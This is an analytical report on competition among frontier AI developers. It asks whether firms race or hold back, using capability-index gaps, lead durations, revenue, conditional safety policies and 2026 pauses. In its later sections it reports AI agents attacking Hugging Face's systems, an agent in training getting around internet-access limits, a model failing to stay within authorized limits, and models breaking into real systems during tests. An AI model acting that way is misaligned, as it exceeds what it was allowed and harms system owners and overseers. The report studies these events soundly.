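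Using regressions, Cockburn and Henderson found that the firms' spending was only weakly correlated after accounting for demand and for scientific advances that would attract every firm at once. The second prediction also failed, since firms were more productive when their rivals did well. They take this as evidence that firms learn from each other's research.

The results count against the simple idea that each drug company speeds up whenever a rival does. They do not rule out strategic behaviour, as Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge, because theory allows for many patterns. In the patent races described earlier, for instance, a firm that falls behind may slow down when its rival speeds up, which would weaken the correlation. The study also covers only drug discovery, measured by patents, and firms may race harder in later stages of development. AI firms learn from each other's research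 too, so one firm's breakthrough may help its rivals more than a winner-take-all model predicts.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988 and found signs of strategic behaviour, as firms that trailed the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader was. Patent-race models in which followers give up predict the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that each generation of drives gave followers another chance to take the lead, unlike a race for a single prize. A clear leader in AI may therefore be unable to count on its rivals giving up.

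Competition can also speed up work at the expense of its quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Their results go into a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which rates each structure on standard measures of quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each project looked before it began. The most promising projects attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and produced worse structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race to publish was at least part of the cause.

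These races were far from winner-take-all. In *Scooped!*, a related paper, Hill and Stein found that the team that published second received only about a fifth fewer citations than the first. A moderate advantage was apparently enough to make scientists rush. But their mistakes mostly made published results less useful, and later researchers could improve those results. If an AI firm cuts corners in the same way, the harm may be irreversible.

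### Which industry is closest to frontier AI

The car industry is the closest match in number of firms, with four main defendants in the American case and three groups in the German one. The carmakers were also large, established companies that had to watch only a few rivals of similar standing.

AI resembles structural biology more than the German car industry in how much competitors can see of each other's work. A structural biology team sees a competitor's structure when it is published but may not know beforehand how close the competitor is to finishing, much as an AI firm sees a rival's release but not the training run behind it. The German carmakers had much better information, because their engineers told each other their plans.

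Frontier AI looks most like the disk drive industry in how it rewards the leading firm. A disk drive maker could profit from having the best product but might lose its lead in the next generation. A drug patent, by contrast, protects one compound for many years, although similar drugs can still compete with it. The comparison with disk drives would fail if having the leading AI model gave a developer enough of an advantage in building the next one to keep its lead.

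The car industry, which best matches frontier AI in the number of firms, held back technology. The two industries that best match it in how easily rivals can observe each other and how the prize is divided showed signs of racing. The small number of AI firms is therefore a weak reason to expect restraint, particularly since the carmakers talked to each other and were withholding something few customers would pay for.

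The time horizon is the hardest condition to match. If AI firms expect to compete over many more generations of models, disk drives are again the closest comparison. If they expect one firm to gain a permanent lead, a single race to solve a protein structure is closer, though the losing scientists can start on another protein. None of these industries faced a serious risk that one firm's product would end every firm's profits, so we cannot infer from their history how much the risk of disaster would change AI firms' behaviour.

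## Observability, prize and time horizon in the frontier AI market

Once an AI firm releases a model, its rivals can test it the same day and read its system card, the developer's description of the model's abilities and risks. They learn much less about a model still in training, so a firm is harder to monitor when its unreleased models are far ahead of its released ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on a common scale by combining results from many tests into one score per model. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is worth a little less than a month of progress. The table uses that rate to convert each developer's distance from the top score in late May 2026 into months.

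| Developer | Best released model | Score | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.1 |

The scores are estimates. GPT-5.5 Pro's uncertainty range is about 156 to 167, so Google and Anthropic may have been level with OpenAI.

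### What the firms keep to themselves

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several unreleased models in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It kept o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering), secret for about ten months, until September 2024. Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, much sooner. Shlegeris reports that Anthropic published test results one month after it began using the model internally, while *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the period of internal use before the announcement at six weeks or more.

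These cases suggest that the gap has narrowed, but the periods being compared aren't all equivalent. GPT-4's seven months start at the end of pretraining and include later training and safety work, while the figures for Mythos Preview start when staff could already use the model. Anthropic also disclosed Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, so outsiders had to rely largely on the firm's own results.

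Shlegeris guesses that working inside a leading AI firm gives someone about as much information useful for AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He considers early knowledge of capabilities a secondary part of this advantage, because competition now pushes firms to release models soon after testing them. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2026 report by METR, which tests frontier models, on the gap between internal and public capabilities, but their model does not depend on a particular estimate of its size.

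At 14 points a year, a gap of six weeks equals 1.6 points and a gap of 2.5 months equals 2.9. The top three firms in the table are only 3.2 points apart. A firm that trails on public scores may therefore be ahead privately, and its rivals could not tell from those scores.

Firms learn some of what public tests miss through rumours. Shlegeris writes that some firms track gossip about their competitors well, but firms can still misjudge what others know. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the training method behind o1. V3, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, also surprised employees of American AI firms.

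Delaying releases for safety can make restraint in training harder to verify. If a firm withholds its best model, rivals see less of what it can do, and they may suspect that the firm is using the model to build the next one. Shlegeris expects secrecy to grow if one firm pulls ahead because its AI speeds up its research, since that firm would be under less pressure to release. Rivals would be less able to observe the leader's progress just as the advantage of being first was growing.

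Governments may learn more than rivals do. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover risks from models that firms use internally. According to Shlegeris, SB 53 requires firms to report to a state office every three months. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a firm starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, but would give some security information only to regulators. Tacit coordination depends on what rivals know, so a confidential report helps only if the regulator acts on it or publishes enough for rivals to judge a firm's pace.

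### Seeing a slowdown in training

The number of releases is a poor measure of how fast firms are training. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them since 7 October. The pace rose from fewer than one a week to about two a week in the last six weeks. Yet in September OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models. Firms can keep releasing models from earlier training runs, and many of the 44 were smaller or cheaper versions.

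Test scores are more informative but slow. Suppose a firm that has kept up with the 14-point yearly rise halves its speed. It then falls behind its old path by about 0.6 points a month. If rivals notice only when the shortfall reaches three points, roughly the gap between first and third place in the table, they need about five months, or about two and a half if the firm stops completely. The delay between training and release adds to both figures. Even then, rivals would not know that the firm had chosen to slow down, because a disappointing model could also result from a failed experiment.

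Measuring models during training would shorten this delay. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training curves and asked AI firms to adopt a shared measure of loss as a standard for pacing. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki's version can also be expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

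A model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, changes throughout training, so firms would not have to wait for a release to compare their progress. But the figures are comparable only if every firm tests on the same text and splits it into tokens the same way. Loss also leaves out much of what a model gains in later training, when it learns by trial and error. A firm could also publish an accurate loss curve for one training run while hiding another. Rivals would still need access to a firm's computing records, or an evaluator they trusted, to know that it had slowed down.

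### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release. The next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's data that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

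That count includes cases in which a firm overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 changes of leading firm since GPT-4. Its count ends at a top score of 174, which the leading models had in late November 2026. If the count runs to that month, a firm kept the lead for a little under three months on average.

By then it was hard to name a leader. In *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its most expensive setting, but the top models tied at 62 at the next setting down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206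 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance.

Such short leads encourage restraint in the theory of repeated games, because rivals can soon retaliate, but encourage speed in the theory of patent races, because a short sprint can put any of the leaders in front. Racing would also produce frequent changes of leader, so these changes cannot be evidence that the firms were holding back during these years.

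### What the leader earns

Parekh puts annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. If these were the prizes for first and second place in a Tullock contest, each firm would spend only about 3 percent of the larger prize on trying to come first, compared with 25 percent if the loser got nothing. But the two firms' models were also equally capable, so their similar revenues are little guide to what either would earn if it fell a year behind.

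OpenAI studied how much its customers value better models in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). It reports that between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Across 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing, those whose tasks gained more from a new model tended to shift more of their requests to frontier models. The correlation was only 0.34, which could easily arise by chance with so few departments. The study covers only OpenAI's users, so it cannot show how many customers leave a firm when a rival has a better model.

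Many customers don't need the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Prices in November also differed widely. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at 40 dollars per million tokens of output, the price Anthropic had set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs 4.50 dollars. The matching top prices could reflect tacit collusion or hard competition between similar products. Either way, they show that a firm can respond faster to a rival's price than to its training.

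The long-run prize depends on how many firms can survive. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines a fiercely competitive market whose cost structure may concentrate it further. According to *AI monopolies*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that commissioned the study, training the most advanced models requires so much computing power and data that the top of the market may become extremely concentrated. Korinek and Vipra also consider the risk that the market will tip, with one firm's advantage growing until it takes most of the customers.

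The summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* mentions prices close to the level expected when firms compete only on price and undercut one another almost to cost. It also mentions a new entrant that reached the top within 17 months. Both findings suggest that a lead brought little lasting market power when the paper appeared. Further concentration would leave fewer firms to coordinate, but being one of the few survivors is a large prize, and firms may race for it until the market has settled.

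### Whether a small lead could become permanent

The lead in frontier AI could change hands every few weeks for years and then stay with one firm. The usual argument is that as AI takes over more of the research that improves AI, the firm with the best model would do research faster than its rivals and so build a still better model. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho writes that the frontier firms can also run more copies of the best AI than their rivals, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 he judged the effect noticeable at most, but expected it to become important within a few years.

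Followers have so far kept up mainly by copying. After OpenAI released o1, several firms built reasoning models within months, sometimes with a fraction of the computing power. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which one firm jumps ahead with a new method, others work out what it did, and the gap closes.

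Firms can also train their models on a rival model's answers, a practice called distillation. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens of output were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models, and that the Chinese firm MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. He guesses that distillation makes a follower's computing power several times more effective. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

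Invented numbers can illustrate how strong the feedback would have to be. Suppose that copying alone would halve a follower's lag every four months. A follower three months behind would then gain about half a month on the leader each month, so the leader's own research would have to go about 50 percent faster than the follower's to keep the lead. The follower also uses AI in its research, and its AI is only three months older, so three months of extra progress would have to give the leader that 50 percent advantage. The requirement would be lower if copying were slower or if the leader had more chips to run its AI.

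The measurements do not show such a break by November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were level. But index scores may not reflect an advantage that exists only inside a firm, and a feedback effect too weak to detect now could grow. This record is therefore good evidence about ordinary leads but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research.

Firms act on what they believe the prize to be, so even a small chance of a permanent lead can be enough to make them race. In the earlier example combining a repeated game with a race, three firms could hold back only if the prize was worth less than about 29 periods of one firm's profit. Suppose a temporary lead is worth 5 periods' profit and a permanent one 300. A firm would race if it saw more than an 8 percent chance of a lead being permanent, so even a firm that was 90 percent sure no lead could last would race.

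### When the firms expect the contest to end

Investors seem to expect these companies to last. Parekh values Anthropic, which is publicly traded, at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI, which is still privately owned, at $1.25 trillion. That is about 15 and 18 times annual revenue, respectively, and only part of that revenue can become profit. Shareholders who pay such prices must be counting on either many years of profit or an enormous prize, but the valuations alone are not enough to tell which. A public listing lengthens a firm's time horizon if managers try to protect its long-term value, but may shorten it if they worry about the next quarter's results.

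The firms have also promised to buy computing power far into the future. Parekh puts these commitments at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, about eleven times a year's revenue in each case. The commitments give both firms a reason to avoid a disaster that would end their business, but they also make slowing down costly, because the firms must pay whether or not revenue grows. Levenstein and Suslow found that financial weakness in one member was an important cause of cartel breakup, and an AI firm that struggled to pay for its chips could disrupt coordination in the same way.

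Forecasts disagree about how long the present rivalry will continue. In November 2026, Elbadil reported a warning from OpenAI's research that AI's contribution to AI research could make progress too fast for conventional safety tools during 2027. Elbadil also reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, considers the coming year's decisions crucial for keeping humans in control. Ho, writing in April, described a slower contest in which Chinese firms were unlikely to narrow the gap much within two to three years because of American export controls on chips. He found the period after that harder to predict, but his analysis assumes that the race will still be undecided around 2029.

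These beliefs affect restraint through the discount factor. The next table keeps the earlier example's weight of 0.95 for a firm that is sure the rivalry will continue, and assumes that the chance of the rivalry ending is the same every month.

| Even chance that the contest is decided within | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly discount factor | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

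Whether a discount factor is high enough depends on how fast rivals can respond. Ho uses a round figure of three months for a training run. With six more weeks of internal testing, a firm that starts training when it sees a rival's release can respond after four and a half months. By the formula for price competition, three firms could sustain restraint with that lag only if they thought the contest had less than an even chance of being decided within about eight months. For five firms, the figure is about fifteen months. Someone who believed in November 2026 that one firm would win during 2027 could therefore have a time horizon near or below the limit, while someone with Ho's expectations would have one well above it.

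The formula leaves out the prize for winning, which can make a firm race at any discount factor. How the firms expect the race to end also matters. Wang warned about losing control of AI, and a firm that shares this fear may not expect anyone to win. Fear that a rival will win and fear of losing control both lower the discount factor, but racing makes loss of control more likely, so a firm that fears it has a reason to slow down.

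### The leaders and those who could overtake them

Three firms are at or near the top, and they are fairly equal in revenue, value and test scores, which makes restraint easier in a repeated game. Meta was less than four months behind OpenAI in May. If it counts as a fourth firm, the number of firms is less favourable to restraint, since groups of four in laboratory markets rarely held back from competing without talking to each other.

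Competitors close behind the leading firms limit how long the leaders could hold back. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Many Chinese firms publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch study of 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when its estimated score is too close to the closed model's to be sure which is better. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

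Epoch warns that these figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading firms do not release all their best models. The lag also differs by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. That is near the low end of Amodei's estimate in May, reported by Axios, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios contrasts his estimate with a model Moonshot released ten weeks later, which rivalled the best American models on key tests, but a strong general score does not show that a model has caught up in hacking.

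A lag normally measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model scored 60, so Z.ai could have needed much longer than 3.4 months to reach the frontier.

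The difference matters if the leaders pause. At its usual speed, a follower that is four months behind catches up after four months, before a six-month pause ends. If it moves at half speed because it has no new models to copy, it needs eight months. A follower at full speed would also need eight months if the leaders slowed to half speed instead of stopping. With the average Chinese lag of seven months, a follower at full speed would still be a month behind when the six-month pause ended. Ho's evidence suggests that followers would slow down without the leaders' models to learn from. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and Ho doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold difference.

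If the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has gone, followers do not add to it until they catch up, so the leaders can pause for about that long. But a less advanced model may already be dangerous if customers misuse it. Epoch used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Withholding a better closed model would not have prevented that, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

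The group of outside firms is changing. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is a closed model, and Meta has moved away from its earlier commitment to open weights, though it says it may return. If Chinese developers keep their best models closed, fewer firms outside the leading group can build on them. Restraint would then depend more on whether Alibaba, Moonshot and their rivals also held back when they reached the frontier.

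The table gives the direction in which each condition pushes and how confident one can be about that direction.

| Condition | Measurement, 2025–2026 | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability of released models | Rivals can test a model on the day of its release | Restraint | High |
| Observability of training | Recent models stay internal for a month or more; test scores take months to show a slowdown | Racing | Medium |
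| Length of a lead | Median of about seven weeks per model, and an average of nearly three months per firm | Restraint if rivals can retaliate, racing if they compete for one final prize | Low |
| Revenue of the leaders | About $81 billion and $70 billion a year, with similar models | Restraint | Low |
| Chance of a permanent lead | No sign of one in public scores, but a small chance may be enough to matter | Racing | Medium |
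| Time horizon | Values of 15 to 18 times revenue, against warnings that 2027 is decisive | Unclear | Low |
| Number and symmetry of leaders | Three firms close together, with Meta less than four months behind in May 2026 | Weakly towards restraint | Low |
| Followers outside the group | Average lag of four to six months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models | Racing, if a slowdown lasts longer than the lag | Medium |

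## What the AI firms have done: conditional commitments, pauses and calls to slow down

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had written policies that depend on what rivals do, paused some of their own training, and called publicly for a slower pace. Tacit coordination could explain all of this, but a firm may also pause to fix its own security, or call for a slowdown to please investors and regulators.

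### Written policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company, whatever its rivals did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

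Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other firms, it could have said so in the policy. In repeated-game theory, however, a conditional promise can do more for coordination than an unconditional one. If a firm will hold back no matter what its rivals do, they have no reason to hold back in return.

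The table summarizes the conditional commitments in Anthropic's version 3.0 and a similar clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks.

| Firm | Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
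| Anthropic | All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic | One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, subject to three conditions |

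A firm following a trigger strategy holds back from the start and races only after it sees a rival defect. Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors has the opposite default, because it applies only once Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are safe. If two firms adopted this rule and each waited for such evidence from the other, both could keep racing without breaking their commitments. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by promising to publish evidence of its own safety, and hopes its rivals will do the same.

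Because all competitors must qualify, the commitment also becomes weaker as the number of firms grows. If each competitor had an 80 percent chance of qualifying, independently of the others, the condition would hold 64 percent of the time with three firms and 41 percent with five.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is closer to patent-race theory, in which a firm whose rival is far behind can safely slow down. The promise lapses when, in Anthropic's words, "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Leads in frontier AI have rarely lasted more than a few months, so the promise would seldom bind Anthropic for long.

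Both promises apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic's working definition describes as AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. AI may be close to that threshold. According to The Straits Times, METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR may have used a baseline other than the 2018–2024 pace.

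Under its clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has defected by releasing or developing the dangerous system. It can then reduce its safeguards in that area if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly admits the change, and if it keeps them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 30. OpenAI could drop no lower than 31. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not go lower in response, because OpenAI would remain the more careful of the two. However, a single reckless firm could still lead every firm with such a clause to lower its standards.

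The clause is a weak threat. OpenAI could win back some customers by relaxing its safeguards, which might discourage a rival from defecting. But the condition about overall risk rules out the damaging retaliation that trigger strategies use. The clause also covers only safeguards, so a rival that trained faster with equally good safeguards would not activate it.

Neither firm's policy prevents it from pausing for other reasons. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. That freedom makes a pause easier to start but does little to help rivals predict when one will happen or how long it will last.

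### From conditional offers to pauses

Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos in January were conditional too, since they concerned a pause that every competitor would join. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The blog called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. In July, employees of frontier firms publicly described the same difficulty in the statement described earlier.

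Anthropic had already held back one model, Mythos, by then. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld it from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This resembles the case in Anthropic's policy where the company is clearly ahead. However, delaying the release may not have slowed the training of later models.

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced work that could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra, its next major model, until it could meet stricter security requirements.

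On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it planned to deploy. It was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed until these runs met the company's requirements, however long that took. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk and would need stronger safeguards for release.

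Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing power.

Anthropic also paused some work in August. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

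### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that these separate measures were not enough. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up AI research across the industry since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could cause harm that nobody had asked for. He feared that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take control of much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if firms used it for safety research.

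He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier firm would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step whatever other firms did.
- Firms in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.
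- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic thus went first in opening itself to observation, while its limits on speed still depended on what others did. This order makes sense in the dynamic models, where a firm gains more by slowing down if its rivals can quickly confirm that it has. Opening its records is also a smaller sacrifice for a firm than slowing down, so promising to do so is weaker evidence that it would let rivals gain on it.

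OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI had discussed this for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

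Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position shows that a firm can genuinely delay a model even if it rejects coordination.

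OpenAI paused again later that month. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it instead to earlier incidents involving government websites. On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

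The firms continued to release other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved the previous version.

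### What became of the promises

Anthropic took 33 days to begin carrying out its promise about evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI took 65 days and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention the pledge.

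The main dispute is over whom the evaluators can talk to and what they can read. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak with employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

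Anthropic may also have delivered less than it promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither firm provides fully employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Even limited access could shorten the detection lag, particularly since METR now works inside both firms. But the evaluators' main job is to assess safety, and their findings help coordination only if they also show how fast a firm is progressing. METR's finding about Anthropic did, but news that a rival is improving nearly twice as fast could encourage OpenAI to race.

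Anthropic's largest step was to postpone pretraining until January. Its rivals could have known about this before Amodei's announcement on 30 November. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month in its 26 October filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

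Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it becomes better at detecting misuse, and delayed full internal use of one model. It has said it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also adopted a rule against using a new frontier model for research on more capable models in the first 14 days after training. Safety research is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait absurdly short and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches the level he fears. Over six generations, the rule would add up to 12 weeks, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add up to 12 to 18 months.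 Both totals overstate the slowdown, because a firm can continue research with its previous model while it waits.

### Three readings of the record

The firms may have begun to hold back together. They may instead have reacted separately, each to its own incidents and test results. Or the talk of slowing down may serve other ends, such as attracting investors or obtaining rules that protect established firms. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

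| | Mutual restraint | Separate reactions | Talk that serves other ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's pace after a rival pauses | Slower, once it learns of the pause | Unchanged | Unchanged, or faster if it can win customers |
| When a firm ends its own pause | When a rival races, or when safety work has caught up | When it has fixed its own problem | When the pause becomes expensive |
| Pauses without an incident at the firm | Likely | Unlikely | Likely only if cheap or useful for publicity |

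OpenAI's pauses are best explained as separate reactions. They followed its own incidents and tests, and Glaese tied their length to OpenAI's own requirements. OpenAI also restarted its largest run on 28 August, three days before Anthropic posted about its own pause, so it was not waiting for Anthropic to slow down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI felt an urgent need to prepare for similar AI development outside the company, so he was evidently not counting on rivals to hold back. Under the definition used here, a pause to fix a firm's own problem does not count as restraint.

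Anthropic's delay in the autumn is harder to explain this way. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused it. The delay also came soon after OpenAI's September pause, as would be expected if the firms were practising mutual restraint. But Amodei said Anthropic had acted to hold itself to a higher standard, and he did not make the length of the delay depend on OpenAI or Google.

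The order of events is weak evidence that the firms were responding to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic each began about two pauses in training in the 18 weeks from mid-July. Even if they had started them independently and at random, a pause by one would have been followed by a pause by the other within six weeks about half the time.

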